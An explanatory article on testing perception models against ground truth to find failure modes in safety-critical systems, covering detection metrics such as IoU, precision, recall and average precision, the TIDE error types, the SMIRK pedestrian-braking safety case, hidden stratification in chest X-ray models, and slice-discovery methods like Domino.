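# Checking perception models against ground truth to find failure modes in safety-critical systems

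## What is compared with what when a perception model is tested?

A perception model is a program that has learned from examples to turn sensor data, such as camera images, laser scans (lidar), radar echoes or medical images, into a description of what the data shows. The description lists objects with their classes and positions, or marks regions. Engineers test the model by running it on data for which they already have the correct answers, called the ground truth, and comparing its output with those answers. Each disagreement is an error. In error analysis, engineers trace errors back to the inputs that produced them and look for kinds of error that recur, so that they can be fixed. Where a wrong output can kill, as in a car that brakes by itself, the comparison must also support a claim that the system is safe enough to use.

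A pedestrian detector with a single forward-facing camera can show how the comparison works. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents one, called SMIRK, with its full safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. SMIRK brakes a car when a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. When radar detects an object ahead with a time to collision under four seconds, a neural network uses the camera image to decide whether the object is a pedestrian. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, and its developers stress that nobody should put it in a real vehicle.

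### The output and the labels

SMIRK's network belongs to the YOLO ("You Only Look Once") family of object detectors. It divides the image into a grid, and each cell predicts boxes around possible objects. Each prediction has a rectangle in pixel coordinates, a class such as "pedestrian", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Several cells often predict nearly the same box for the same person, so a clean-up step removes the duplicates. The confidence score ranks the predictions but need not be a true probability, so boxes with a score of 0.9 may be correct more or less than 90% of the time.

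The ground truth has the same form as the model's output but without the score: a box and a class for every pedestrian in the image. People usually draw the boxes, sometimes with help from a stronger offline model. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) defines the perception task as a function T that assigns the correct output to every image x. The model is a function C that approximates T, and a misperception is any image for which C(x) differs from T(x). In practice, engineers have only labels in place of T, and labels contain mistakes. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) found unlabeled pedestrians in KITTI, a standard driving dataset, as well as 85 "pedestrian" labels with no pedestrian inside.

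Testers must also decide which labels count. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) tested eight detectors on 34,720 street images from 31 European cities, with 194,909 labelled pedestrians, all taller than 60 pixels. The most common benchmark for pedestrian detection uses only people from the CityPersons dataset who are at least 50 pixels tall and at least 65% visible. In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025) show a scene in which this rule excludes a pedestrian standing directly in front of the car, so a detector could miss that person without any effect on its score.

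A perception model must be tested on images it did not learn from. A large network can fit the peculiarities of its training images, so a good score on them is weak evidence of how it will perform on new ones. AMLAS, the safety method from the University of York that Borg and colleagues followed, therefore calls for three datasets: development data for training, internal test data for checks along the way, and verification data that has not influenced training at all. The last condition is easy to break. For each detector, Feifel and colleagues kept the version from the training run that scored best on the CityPersons validation images, then reported results on those same images, which probably made the results look somewhat better. Some benchmark organisers withhold the test labels. Khoshkdahan and colleagues had no access to their dataset's test labels, so they tested on its training and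 validation images instead. This is sound only if the detectors never trained on those images, and they chose detectors trained on other datasets, CityPersons and COCO.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

A predicted box almost never matches the label to the pixel, so the comparison needs a tolerance. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. It is 0 for boxes that do not overlap and 1 for identical boxes.

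If a label is 100 pixels wide and 200 high, and a prediction of the same size is shifted 25 pixels to the right, the boxes share 75 × 200 = 15,000 pixels. Together they cover 20,000 + 20,000 − 15,000 = 25,000 pixels, because the shared part counts once, so the IoU is 15,000 / 25,000 = 0.60. With a shift of 40 pixels, the shared area falls to 12,000, the joint area grows to 28,000, and the IoU is 0.43. A threshold of 0.5, the default in the evaluation software described in Voxel51's *Evaluating Detections*, accepts the first prediction and rejects the second. For any sideways shift d of these boxes, the IoU is (100 − d) / (100 + d), which reaches 0.5 when d is a third of the width. The predicted box for a distant pedestrian 20 pixels wide therefore fails at a shift of only seven pixels. IoU is also the same whether the box shifts towards the car's path or away from it. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object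 Detection* (2026) criticises such measures for treating many kinds of error alike.

In the procedure that Khoshkdahan and colleagues use, the evaluation program then matches predictions to labels in order of confidence, starting with the highest. It pairs each prediction with the label it overlaps most, provided the IoU is at least 0.5. Each pair is a hit, or true positive. An unpaired prediction is a false alarm, or false positive, including a second box on a pedestrian whose label is already paired. Any label left unpaired is a miss, or false negative.

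Under these rules, the box with an IoU of 0.43 counts as a false alarm and the pedestrian counts as a miss, although the network plainly responded to the right person. By default, Voxel51's software also counts both errors when the box fits well but has the wrong class, such as "cyclist".

Three ratios summarise the counts:

- Precision is hits divided by all predictions.
- Recall is hits divided by all labelled objects.
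- Miss rate is misses divided by all labelled objects, or one minus recall.

In Voxel51's sample evaluation, the detector found about 580 of the 783 labelled people (a recall of 0.74) and missed about 200. It also produced roughly 700 boxes that matched no labelled person, which brought its precision to 0.45.

### The confidence threshold

Those ratios depend on how many of the proposals the engineer chooses to believe. The confidence threshold is the score below which the system discards a proposal. As MathWorks' *Evaluate Object Detector Performance* explains, raising it removes doubtful boxes, which usually means fewer false alarms, but some of the doubtful boxes contain real objects, and these become misses. Khoshkdahan and colleagues measured the effect on misses. Three of their eight detectors give an idea of the range:

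| Miss rate at a confidence threshold of | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN | 1.2% | 5.6% | 8.1% | 10.8% |
| F2DNet | 3.6% | 11.4% | 20.1% | 39.5% |
| YOLOv12-S, fine-tuned on pedestrians | 3.4% | 22.9% | 33.6% | 56.8% |

The miss rates of F2DNet and the YOLO model are level at a score threshold of 0 but differ by more than eleven points at 0.25. Each network spreads its scores differently, so a threshold of 0.5 is strict for one and mild for another, and a miss rate reported without its threshold means very little.

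The good results in the column for 0 come with false alarms, which Feifel and colleagues counted for 44 detectors, all of designs from 2022 or earlier. They looked at clearly visible pedestrians within about 22 metres, the distance they calculated an automatic emergency brake needs to stop a car travelling at 30 km/h. For each detector, they found the threshold at which it missed the fewest of these pedestrians, then counted the "ghosts", false alarms unconnected to any pedestrian. The lowest count was 0.48 ghosts per image. At ten images a second, the rate Borg and colleagues require, that is about five ghosts a second before any filtering across successive images. Seven of the 44 detectors still missed one of the 348 near pedestrians at a threshold of 0.01.

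Researchers use average precision (AP) to compare models without fixing a confidence threshold. They lower the threshold from 1 to 0, record precision and recall at each step, and average the precision over all values of recall. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over all classes. Both still depend on the IoU threshold. In a MathWorks sample with 397 objects, a detector's mAP falls from 0.90 at an IoU threshold of 0.5 to 0.60 at 0.75 and 0.49 at 0.9.

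An average of this kind is of little use to a safety engineer, because a car runs its detector at one threshold and the people in its path are a small part of the test set. Feifel and colleagues counted 348 near pedestrians in their benchmark images and 1,269 clearly visible ones in the background. The detector design that came second on the benchmark's standard score came last on the near pedestrians when only ghost detections counted as false alarms. *EPSM* (2025) points out that AP and mAP also don't account for how fast an object is moving.

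### Error, failure and harm

Borg and colleagues wrote narrower requirements for SMIRK. The network may miss at most 7% of pedestrians who are within 50 metres and less than four seconds from a collision. In 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, it may miss no pedestrian within 80 metres more than once. These requirements apply within SMIRK's operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which its developers intend it to work, which are rural roads and not, for example, a city centre. The draft United Nations rules for automated driving also emphasise defining the ODD, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A UN forum has since adopted the rules, UN News (2026) reports.

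A failure mode is a kind of error that keeps occurring under a condition that someone can describe. Khoshkdahan and colleagues found a clear candidate when they tested the eight detectors at a threshold of 0.25. On average, the miss rate was 21 percentage points higher when the view of an ankle, knee or hip was obstructed, compared with about 5 points higher for an eye, ear or nose. Pedestrians behind parked cars are the typical case. Images that share such a condition form a slice of the test data.

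The word "failure" causes trouble here, because safety standards use it for something larger. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) warns that standards do not agree on these terms, and adopts a definition under which a failure is a system's inability to perform a required function within specified limits. By that definition a missed pedestrian in one image is no failure of the car. It helps to keep three events apart:

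- A model's error is an output that differs from the ground truth, such as no box around a pedestrian in one image.
- A system's failure is a breach of what the whole system must do, such as a car that does not brake for a pedestrian in its path.
- Harm, in the definition from ISO/IEC Guide 51, is injury or damage to people's health, to property or to the environment.

A perception error does not always lead to hazardous behaviour, and hazardous behaviour does not always lead to a collision. If the network misses a pedestrian in one image but detects her in the next, a tenth of a second later, the car can still brake in time. If the misses continue and the car does not brake, the driver may brake or the pedestrian may step back. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation*, describe the same chain from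 the regulator's perspective. A hazard stays latent until hazardous behaviour, such as not slowing down properly, coincides with a pedestrian nearby, and even then someone may be able to prevent the collision. Salay and colleagues note that a miss may be hazardous close to the car but harmless far away, so they define patterns of error over a stretch of driving, such as misses within 20 metres in at least 30% of the images.

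Their paper also illustrates the wide gap between the levels. An earlier safety-case template gives two sample claims without connecting their numbers: that a vehicle has at most 89 crashes per million miles, and that a detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them.

A car can also fail when its perception model is faultless, for instance because the camera breaks. The standard ISO 26262 covers malfunctions of electrical and electronic parts, while ISO 21448 covers systems that work as built but perform too poorly for the situation. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) places a photodetector's loss of sensitivity under ISO 26262, and light scattered by droplets or dust in the air mainly under ISO 21448. ISO 21448 also applies when the camera is intact and the network runs correctly but they overlook a pedestrian.

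Engineers call a system fail-safe if it reaches a safe state when one of its parts fails. In a railway track circuit, for example, a broken wire has the same effect as a train on the line, and the signal turns red. A missed pedestrian doesn't fit this scheme well, because the detector's output is the same as for an empty road and nothing appears to be broken. Designers therefore add runtime monitors, which check during operation whether the perception output is reliable. SMIRK's monitor rejects camera input that does not resemble the training data. Braking is not a harmless default either. Borg and colleagues rated the severity of a missed pedestrian as very high, but noted that the driver can still brake. They judged that braking for something that isn't there can also be fatal, and that the driver would have no chance to counteract it.

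## How does a tool lead from a score to the images behind it?

An engineer who sees that a detector has a recall of 0.8 knows that it missed a fifth of the labelled objects, but not which ones. The evaluation program identifies the missed objects when it computes the score, because it counts hits and misses by pairing individual predictions with labels. If it saves the results of this pairing, the engineer can go from the score back to the images.

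### Pairing predictions with labels

Many tools follow the matching procedure of COCO, a large dataset of everyday photographs with its own benchmark. Piotr Dollár and Tsung-Yi Lin wrote the evaluation code in 2015. Like the procedure that Khoshkdahan and colleagues use, it goes through the predictions from most to least confident and pairs each with the unpaired label it overlaps most, if the IoU reaches the threshold. The code does this separately for each class in each image, with at most 100 predictions each time. It repeats the pairing at ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, so the same box can be a hit at 0.5 and a false alarm at 0.75.

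The program matches each prediction in turn to the best label still available and keeps that match, even when this leaves a later prediction unmatched. *Geometry Matching*, a guide from the testing-software maker Kolena, gives an example with two neighbouring labels, A and B. The more confident prediction has an IoU of 0.5 with A and 0.7 with B, so it is matched to B. The less confident one overlaps only B, with an IoU of 0.6, but B is already matched. The program reports a false alarm and a miss, although matching the first prediction to A and the second to B would have given two hits. Pedestrians walking side by side can produce this arrangement, and an engineer who opens such an image will find two errors caused by the matching rule.

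Implementations also differ in how they match predictions to labels. In Kolena's outline, the program picks the label with the highest IoU before checking whether that label is already matched, so a prediction can go unmatched even though another label would have qualified. PASCAL VOC, an older benchmark, requires an IoU above the threshold, while COCO also accepts one equal to it.

### The record on each object

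FiftyOne, Voxel51's evaluation tool, stores the result of the pairing on the objects themselves. Every predicted box and every label receives three fields:

- its status (true positive, false positive or false negative)
- the identifier of its partner, if it has one
- the IoU of the pair, if there is one

Each image also gets its own totals of hits, false alarms and misses. Voxel51's tutorial *Evaluating Object Detections with FiftyOne* shows the record of one predicted airplane, with a confidence of 0.995, the status "tp" (true positive), an IoU of 0.90 and the identifier of the labelled airplane it matched. The program can use that identifier to find the label, open the image and draw both boxes. Other tools keep similar records. For example, kwcoco stores matched objects as rows of a table, with −1 where an object has no match.

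A missed object provides less information than a false alarm. Its label gives a class and a position, but the detector produced no box and therefore no confidence score. This limits any method that examines predicted boxes one by one. *From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors* (2026) uses the network's internal activity to estimate how likely each predicted box is to be wrong, so it has to leave missed objects out of that estimate and count them separately.

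### From 5,363 cases to a list of images

Voxel51's documentation includes an example of the evaluation on a sample dataset of 200 photographs, which produces 986 hits, 4,131 false alarms and 246 misses. Precision is 986 / (986 + 4,131), or about 19%, and recall is 986 / (986 + 246), or about 80%. The example sets no confidence threshold, which helps explain the roughly 20 false alarms per photograph.

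One command creates 5,363 small pictures, one for each hit, false alarm and miss in these counts. Hits show both the predicted box and the labeled box, false alarms show only the predicted box, and misses show only the labeled box. The user can display all 246 misses, for example, and open the full photograph for any of them.

The stored fields let the user sort and filter instead of looking through all 5,363 pictures. A full benchmark produces far more, since detectors often output over 100,000 predictions, according to *Differences in Detection* (2026). Voxel51's example sorts the photographs by their number of false alarms, largest first, and shows only the predicted boxes that are false alarms. The first photograph in the list, described in Voxel51's *Evaluating Models*, is a plate of carrots. The model had drawn a box around each carrot, but the ground truth had one box around the whole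 plate. COCO allows such a label if the annotator marks it as a crowd, but here the mark was missing. The highest false alarm count in the dataset was therefore at least partly due to a labelling mistake.

This often happens when images are sorted by number of errors, because one bad label in a crowded scene can produce a dozen errors. In the tutorial, which uses a different set of images, a photograph of orange slices ranked near the top for the same reason. It had seven false alarms, but all of the predictions looked correct. The tutorial suggests tagging confident false alarms as "possibly missing" labels and sending them to annotators. Some tools also score each label by how likely it is to be wrong.

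A user can narrow the list further with filters, for example to false alarms with a confidence of at least 0.85 or to boxes smaller than 32 × 32 pixels. For an emergency brake, a list of missed pedestrians sorted by label height would be more useful, since a tall label usually means the person is close.

Misses can't be sorted by confidence, but rerunning the evaluation at a lower confidence threshold separates the objects whose box the original threshold had removed from those that still have no box. The first group can be large. In Khoshkdahan and colleagues' test, F2DNet's miss rate was 20.1% at a threshold of 0.5 and 3.6% at 0, so it had drawn an acceptable box around about four in five of the people it missed at 0.5.

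The same records can show what changed between two versions of a detector. *Differences in Detection* compares two models' predictions object by object, which average scores don't allow. A new version may have higher recall than the old one and still miss pedestrians the old one found.

### Confusion matrices

A confusion matrix is a table with a row for each predicted class and a column for each labelled class. Each cell holds the number of cases with that combination, so correct answers lie on the diagonal. The table covers every possible outcome for an image classifier that gives one answer per image. A detector can also miss an object or draw a box where there is none. *Multiclass Confusion Matrix for Object Detection*, a blog post by the software maker Tenyks, therefore adds a row for undetected objects and a column for "ghost predictions" that match no label.

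The COCO procedure can't fill such a table because it only pairs objects of the same class. Suppose a test set has 100 pedestrians. The detector correctly detects 80, draws well-fitting boxes around 12 more but classifies them as cyclists, and misses the last 8. With pairing by class, the table shows 20 undetected pedestrians, 12 false cyclist detections and no confusion between the two classes. If the program ignores class when it pairs objects, the 12 move to the cell for "labelled pedestrian, predicted cyclist", and 8 undetected pedestrians remain. In FiftyOne, the user has to switch off pairing by class to get this table.

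Matching boxes to labels regardless of class can count a correctly detected object as confused. If the detector puts two boxes on one pedestrian, "cyclist" with a confidence of 0.8 and "pedestrian" with 0.7, the program matches the cyclist box to the label first because its confidence is higher. The pedestrian then counts as confused, although the detector also gave the right answer. Precision and recall should therefore come from a run that matches only within each class. Kolena describes a way to get both these metrics and the class confusions from one run. The program first pairs predictions with labels within each class, then pairs the leftovers regardless of class.

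The cells of the table are links. In Tenyks' example with the KITTI driving dataset, clicking the number of undetected pedestrians opens the images that contain them. Many of these pedestrians were very small, partly hidden or in noisy parts of the image.

### Six types of error

A confusion matrix leaves one common problem out of sight. A box around the right pedestrian that fits too loosely still appears as one ghost and one undetected person. Hoiem, Chodpathumwan and Dai, in *Diagnosing Error in Object Detectors* (2012), introduced finer categories. They studied two detectors from before neural networks took over the field and sorted the most confident false alarms into four groups:

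- poor localization, where the IoU with an object of the right class lies between 0.1 and 0.5, or where a second box covers an object already found
- confusion with a similar class, such as a dog for a cat
- confusion with a dissimilar class
- confusion with the background

In the person class, poor localization accounted for at least half of these false alarms with both detectors. It also caused many misses. When Hoiem and colleagues accepted any box with an overlap of at least 10%, the number of missed objects fell by 40 to 85%, depending on the detector and the class.

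Their scheme treated misses separately from false alarms, and it needed someone to decide which classes are similar. Bolya, Foley and colleagues (2020), in *TIDE*, put both kinds of error into one scheme of six types, which needs only the labels and the detector's output file:

| Type | Condition | Simulated correction |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | IoU of at least 0.5 with a label of the wrong class | Change the class |
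| Localization | IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 with a label of the right class | Move the box onto the label |
| Both | IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 with a label of the wrong class | Delete the box |
| Duplicate | IoU of at least 0.5 with a label of the right class that a higher-scoring box has already taken | Delete the box |
| Background | IoU of at most 0.1 with every label | Delete the box |
| Missed | Label without a match that no classification or localization error accounts for | Remove the label from the count |

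The box shifted by 40 pixels in the first section had an IoU of 0.43 and counted as both a false alarm and a miss. TIDE counts it as a single localization error and does not list the pedestrian under "Missed". TIDE's missed objects are therefore only some of the misses that lower recall, so an engineer who wants to find every pedestrian without an accepted box has to use the stored status.

Bolya and colleagues measure the cost of each type in average precision (AP). They correct all errors of that type, compute AP again and take the difference:

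ΔAP = AP after the correction − AP before it

Suppose, for example, that a test set has two labelled pedestrians. The detector makes one false detection on the background, with a confidence of 0.9, and one correct detection, with a confidence of 0.8. It misses the other pedestrian. At the correct detection, precision and recall are both 1/2, so AP is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Deleting the false detection raises precision to 1 and AP to 0.5, so the background error lowers AP by 0.25. Removing the missed pedestrian from the count instead raises recall to 1 and AP to 0.5, so the missed object also lowers AP by 0.25.

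The gains from correcting each error alone add up to 0.5, but correcting both raises AP from 0.25 to 1, a gain of 0.75. Each correction raises AP more once the other has been made. An earlier COCO tool corrected the error types one after another, which made the gains add up to the total but exaggerated the importance of types corrected late. When Bolya and colleagues moved background errors earlier in that order, the apparent importance of those errors fell sharply. TIDE therefore always measures each correction from the uncorrected result.

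An error's effect on AP also depends on confidence. If the ghost in the small example had a confidence of 0.7, it would rank below the hit, and deleting it would not change AP. The effect therefore depends on the ranking and has no direct relation to danger. This is especially clear in the correction for missed objects, which treats the pedestrian as if she had never been in the image. Bolya and colleagues chose this correction because a new box would need a confidence score, and they found no neutral way to choose one.

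The breakdown is useful when the total hides a trade-off. One modification to Mask R-CNN, a widely used network, rescores its object outlines by how well they seem to fit. This raised AP by only 0.2 points, from 58.1 to 58.3. The AP lost to localization errors fell from 9.3 to 7.8 points, but the loss from background errors rose from 4.5 to 5.1 and the loss from classification errors rose from 3.1 to 3.6. A developer worried about unnecessary braking might prefer the original network, despite its lower AP.

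Some models give no confidence scores, so their AP cannot be recomputed. *Evaluating Large Vision-language Models for Surgical Tool Detection* (2026) tests models that answer a written request with boxes and class names, and it counts the errors of each type instead.

### How settings change the errors

Bolya and colleagues evaluated the same Mask R-CNN predictions on COCO at several IoU thresholds:

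| IoU threshold | AP | Cost of localization errors | Cost of background errors | Cost of missed objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61.7 | 6.2 | 4.1 | 7.0 |
| 0.7 | 49.7 | 18.1 | 2.7 | 7.0 |
| 0.9 | 12.0 | 55.1 | 0.3 | 4.9 |

At a threshold of 0.5, missed objects lower the score the most. At 0.9, nearly every error seems to be a localization problem, although the detector's output is the same. If a team uses such a table to pick its next project, the threshold partly determines the choice. A strict threshold may be right for a robot that has to grip an object. Bolya and colleagues point out that in tumour detection, finding the tumour matters more than the exact box, which a person can correct.

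The confidence threshold also determines which errors appear in the analysis. *Investigating White Blood Cells as a Source of False-Positive Malaria Parasite Detection* (Adeniji, 2026) kept every prediction with a confidence of at least 0.10, while the Voxel51 tutorial kept only those above 0.75. An analysis of how a car would behave should use the same threshold as the car, with a second run at a lower threshold for diagnosis.

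A list of misses can also leave out crowds. In the COCO code, any number of predictions can match a label marked as a crowd, and the code then leaves both the label and those predictions out of the score. This avoids penalizing a detector for boxing each carrot on a plate separately, but it also lets a detector overlook a crowd completely without recording a miss. If annotators mark a group of people at a crossing this way, the list of misses will not contain them. According to Kolena, Open Images, another large dataset, counts a group box with no prediction inside it as a miss. PASCAL VOC has a gap similar to COCO's because its rules ignore any object that an annotator has marked as difficult.

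Even the handling of ignored predictions can change the diagnosis. The LVIS dataset has over 1,200 classes, and its annotators did not check every image for every class, so the evaluation ignores predictions of classes that nobody checked in that image. The first version of TIDE also left these predictions out when it sorted the errors, so an object detected with the wrong class could be counted as missed. After Bolya and colleagues corrected this, nearly all of the missed objects on LVIS became classification errors for the same detectors, and the team had to change a conclusion of its paper.

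### Masks, 3D boxes and tracks

Some models outline an object's shape with a mask of pixels. The pairing procedure stays the same, but IoU compares the two masks instead of two rectangles. FiftyOne compares masks only if the user asks for it. Otherwise it compares the boxes around them, which can hide a poor outline. If a model only assigns a class to every pixel, such as "road" or "person", there are no separate objects to pair, so the program compares the predicted and ground-truth classes pixel by pixel.

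The localization error that TIDE reports can rise because a model has improved. When a better model finds an object for the first time but outlines it badly, the object moves from "Missed" to "Localization". After comparing three models, *Bridging Object Detection and Segmentation with Polygon Detection Transformers* (2026) warns against reading the localization error as a measure of how accurate the outlines are.

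Lidar systems usually report three-dimensional boxes, so IoU compares their volumes. The same position error lowers IoU more for small objects. A pedestrian's box that is 60 centimetres deep fails a threshold of 0.5 if it is more than 20 centimetres too near or too far, even when everything else is correct. The nuScenes driving benchmark avoids this problem by pairing objects according to the distance between their centres on the ground.

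For tracks, which follow an object through a video, the program must also check that each object keeps the same identity. If a tracker gives a pedestrian a new identity halfway across the road, every image still counts as a hit, but the car may lose its record of how she was moving. *TIVE* (2022) offers a toolbox similar to TIDE for models that outline and follow objects in video.

### Where an error is and why it happened

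The stored pair leads an engineer to an image, a box and a label, but it does not contain the reason for the error. Even the names of the error types can mislead. *What's in the Black Box?* (2022) looked inside detectors and found that "localization errors" come mostly from the part of the network that assigns classes, not the part that positions the boxes. This can happen when the network proposes a well-placed box but gives it a lower score than a badly placed one nearby, so the clean-up step keeps the wrong box. An engineer who responded by improving the positioning would be working on the wrong component. TIDE cannot detect this because it reads only the final output.

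Comparing two versions of a detector doesn't settle the cause either if they differ in more than one way. *LAF-YOLOv10 with Partial Convolution Backbone, Attention-Guided Feature Pyramid, Auxiliary P2 Head* (2026) describes several changes to a detector for drone images. The score lost to missed objects fell by 2.1 points to 10.2, which the paper credits to an added component for small objects. It credits the drop in background errors to another component and the better localization to a third. These explanations are plausible, but the breakdown compares only the complete detectors, and it would look the same if one component had produced most of the gain.

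Researchers also often suspect the training data. According to *Are All Marine Species Created Equal?* (2025), studies of underwater detectors had mostly attributed poor results for some species to a shortage of training images, without investigating how the errors arise. Tracing an error to particular training examples requires different methods, known as training-data attribution.

The images often suggest an explanation that may be wrong. If most of the missed pedestrians on a list are in night scenes, darkness seems the likely cause, but those scenes may also be wet, and the people in them may be farther away. *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026) raises this objection to the kind of error analysis that Hoiem and colleagues began and TIDE continued, because several conditions change together in real images. It instead uses artificial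 images in which one condition changes and the others stay fixed.

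## How are single errors grouped into a failure mode, and is the group real?

A radiologist reviewing a chest X-ray model's errors noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed were in patients without a chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition. Patients with a drain are already being treated, but an untreated collapsed lung can be fatal. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) measured how much worse the model did on the untreated patients.

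They used a published neural network and CXR14, a dataset of 112,120 chest X-rays. The radiologist marked each collapsed lung in the test set as "drain" or "no drain", and the team scored the network on the two groups separately. Their main measure was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that the model gives a random image with the condition a higher score than a random image without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

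| Collapsed lungs | Share of cases | AUC | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| With chest drain | 80% | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Without chest drain | 20% | 0.77 | 0.60 |

The overall AUC of 0.87 mostly reflected performance on patients whom doctors had already treated. The model had apparently learned to detect the drain, which is easy to see and common in the training images.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this hidden stratification, meaning that a class contains unlabelled groups and the model does much worse on some of them. They also found it in a hip-fracture model, which detected 98.1% of 643 fractures but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones, missing about four. On X-rays of shoulders, arms and hands, the AUC was 0.98 for images with metal implants and 0.76 for images of worn joints. The weak groups were rare, hard to see or badly labelled, or lacked a feature the model relied on.

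### Two ways to define a slice

The members of a slice share a property that someone can describe. If e is 1 for an object the model gets wrong and 0 for one it gets right, the error rate of a slice S is

error rate of S = (sum of e over the objects in S) / (number of objects in S)

A slice is a set of images that share a property, and it is weak if its error rate exceeds the rate on the whole dataset by a chosen margin. The images must share a property because otherwise the set of all errors would be the weakest possible slice, with an error rate of 100%, and we would learn nothing from it. A useful slice has a description that people can apply to new images before they know whether the model got them right.

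Engineers can define the slices before seeing the errors, so that the errors can't influence the choice. They list the properties that matter, such as night, rain or occlusion, and can base this list on the operational design domain (ODD). They then label the test data accordingly and compute the error rate for each value. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* describes performance on subsets as an important requirement for approval by the US Food and Drug Administration.

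This method finds only what someone thought to list. Hospital records seldom indicate whether an X-ray shows a drain, and *Beyond Metadata* (2026) warns that clinically relevant failures do not always correspond to the metadata that developers have. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that some weaknesses come from properties of the image signal that no record includes.

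The alternative is slice discovery, in which an algorithm searches for groups with many errors and a person works out what their members have in common. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried a simple version, using a standard clustering method to group collapsed lung cases by the network's internal descriptions of them. They then compared a group with many errors to one with few. Only 17% of the cases in the high-error group had a drain, against 84% in the low-error group, so a person comparing the two would have had a good chance of noticing the drains. The same method was little help with X-rays of shoulders, arms and hands, where metal implants appeared in 29% of the high-error group and 26% of the low-error group.

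### Domino

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) turned this idea into a method that also names each group. It was one of the strongest methods of its time, and later work still uses it for comparison. It has three steps.

Domino first converts each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar images. For everyday photographs, it uses CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text. CLIP also converts text into embeddings of the same kind, so the embedding of a photograph of a dog in the snow is close to that of the words "dog in the snow".

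The second step sorts the images into groups with a mixture model. It assumes that each image belongs to one of k groups, and that each group has its own cloud of embeddings, its own mix of labels and its own mix of predictions. The algorithm adjusts the groups to make the observed data as probable as possible, by maximising

Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(group j) × P(zᵢ | group j) × P(yᵢ | group j)^γ × P(ŷᵢ | group j)^γ

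where zᵢ is the embedding of image i, yᵢ its label and ŷᵢ the model's prediction. The number γ sets how much the errors count. At γ = 0 the last two factors equal 1, and the algorithm groups images purely by their embeddings. A large γ favours groups with one type of error, such as "labelled collapsed lung, predicted healthy", even if the images look less alike.

In the third step, Domino describes each group in words. It averages the group's embeddings and subtracts the average embedding of the group's most common class, which removes what all members of that class share. It then compares the result with thousands of candidate phrases and returns the closest one.

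To test the method, Eyuboglu and colleagues needed models with known weaknesses, so they planted them. They built 1,235 test cases from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity, using three kinds of slice:

- In a rare slice, a subclass makes up only 1 to 10% of its class.
- In a correlation slice, the target usually appears together with something else, as collapsed lungs do with drains, and the model fails where the two come apart.
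- In a noisy-label slice, 1 to 30% of the labels in a subclass are wrong.

Some cases used a model trained on the altered data, and these cases counted only if the model was less accurate on the planted slice. But a trained model may also have weaknesses that nobody planted, and an algorithm that found one of those would seem to have failed. Other cases therefore used simulated predictions, with the errors outside the slice scattered at random.

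Domino, the best method of 2022, recovered 36% of the weaknesses, or slices, that its developers had planted, while earlier methods recovered at most 23%. The first phrase it chose to describe a slice was correct in 35 to 41% of the photograph cases, depending on the kind of slice. Its developers warned that such tools could give users a false sense of security.

On correlation slices, the mixture model did worse than simply dividing the images by confusion matrix cell. If a model relies on drains to detect collapsed lungs, for example, the collapsed lungs it misses are mostly those without drains, so its misses already nearly match the slice.

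The choice of embedding also mattered. When Eyuboglu and colleagues replaced CLIP with the tested model's internal activity, the share of correct images among the ten most typical of a slice fell by nearly 15 percentage points. One possible reason, given in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, is that training pushes a network to ignore variations irrelevant to its task, so its embeddings may contain little information about the variation that causes the errors.

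### Searching for groups in a detector's errors

Yu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, do without the mixture model. They link each image to its nearest neighbours in the embedding and look for a set of images that has high error and many internal links. Each image i gets a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, and the algorithm maximises

Σᵢ wᵢ lᵢ + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ wⱼ qᵢⱼ

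where lᵢ is the model's loss on image i, a measure of how wrong it was, and qᵢⱼ is 1 if j is one of i's nearest neighbours and 0 otherwise. The number λ balances error against similarity, and a cap on the total weight limits the size of the slice. On the 886 cases of Domino's benchmark that are public, the ten images ranked highest by each method belonged to the planted slice this often:

| | Correlation | Rare | Noisy labels |
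|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 36.2% | 52.5% | 51.7% |
| Yu and colleagues | 47.4% | 61.1% | 60.6% |

Unlike Domino, which needs a classifier's class probabilities, this method needs only a loss, so it also works on detectors. Yu and colleagues trained a YOLO detector on BDD100K, a large set of driving scenes, and searched for a weak slice of pedestrians. Average precision was 53.8 in the slice and 71.4 overall, and the sample images from the slice all showed night scenes. Because the algorithm picked the slice partly for its high loss, 53.8 is not an estimate of the detector's average precision at night in general.

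A whole-image embedding doesn't suit detectors, because one street scene can contain a dozen pedestrians of whom the detector missed two. *VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), a tool developed with the car supplier Bosch, instead cuts out each miss, false alarm and hit. It embeds the object and, to include its surroundings, a region twice its size, then joins the two embeddings. The tool then looks for dense clusters among the misses and false alarms, leaves out isolated errors, and has language models write an explanation for each cluster.

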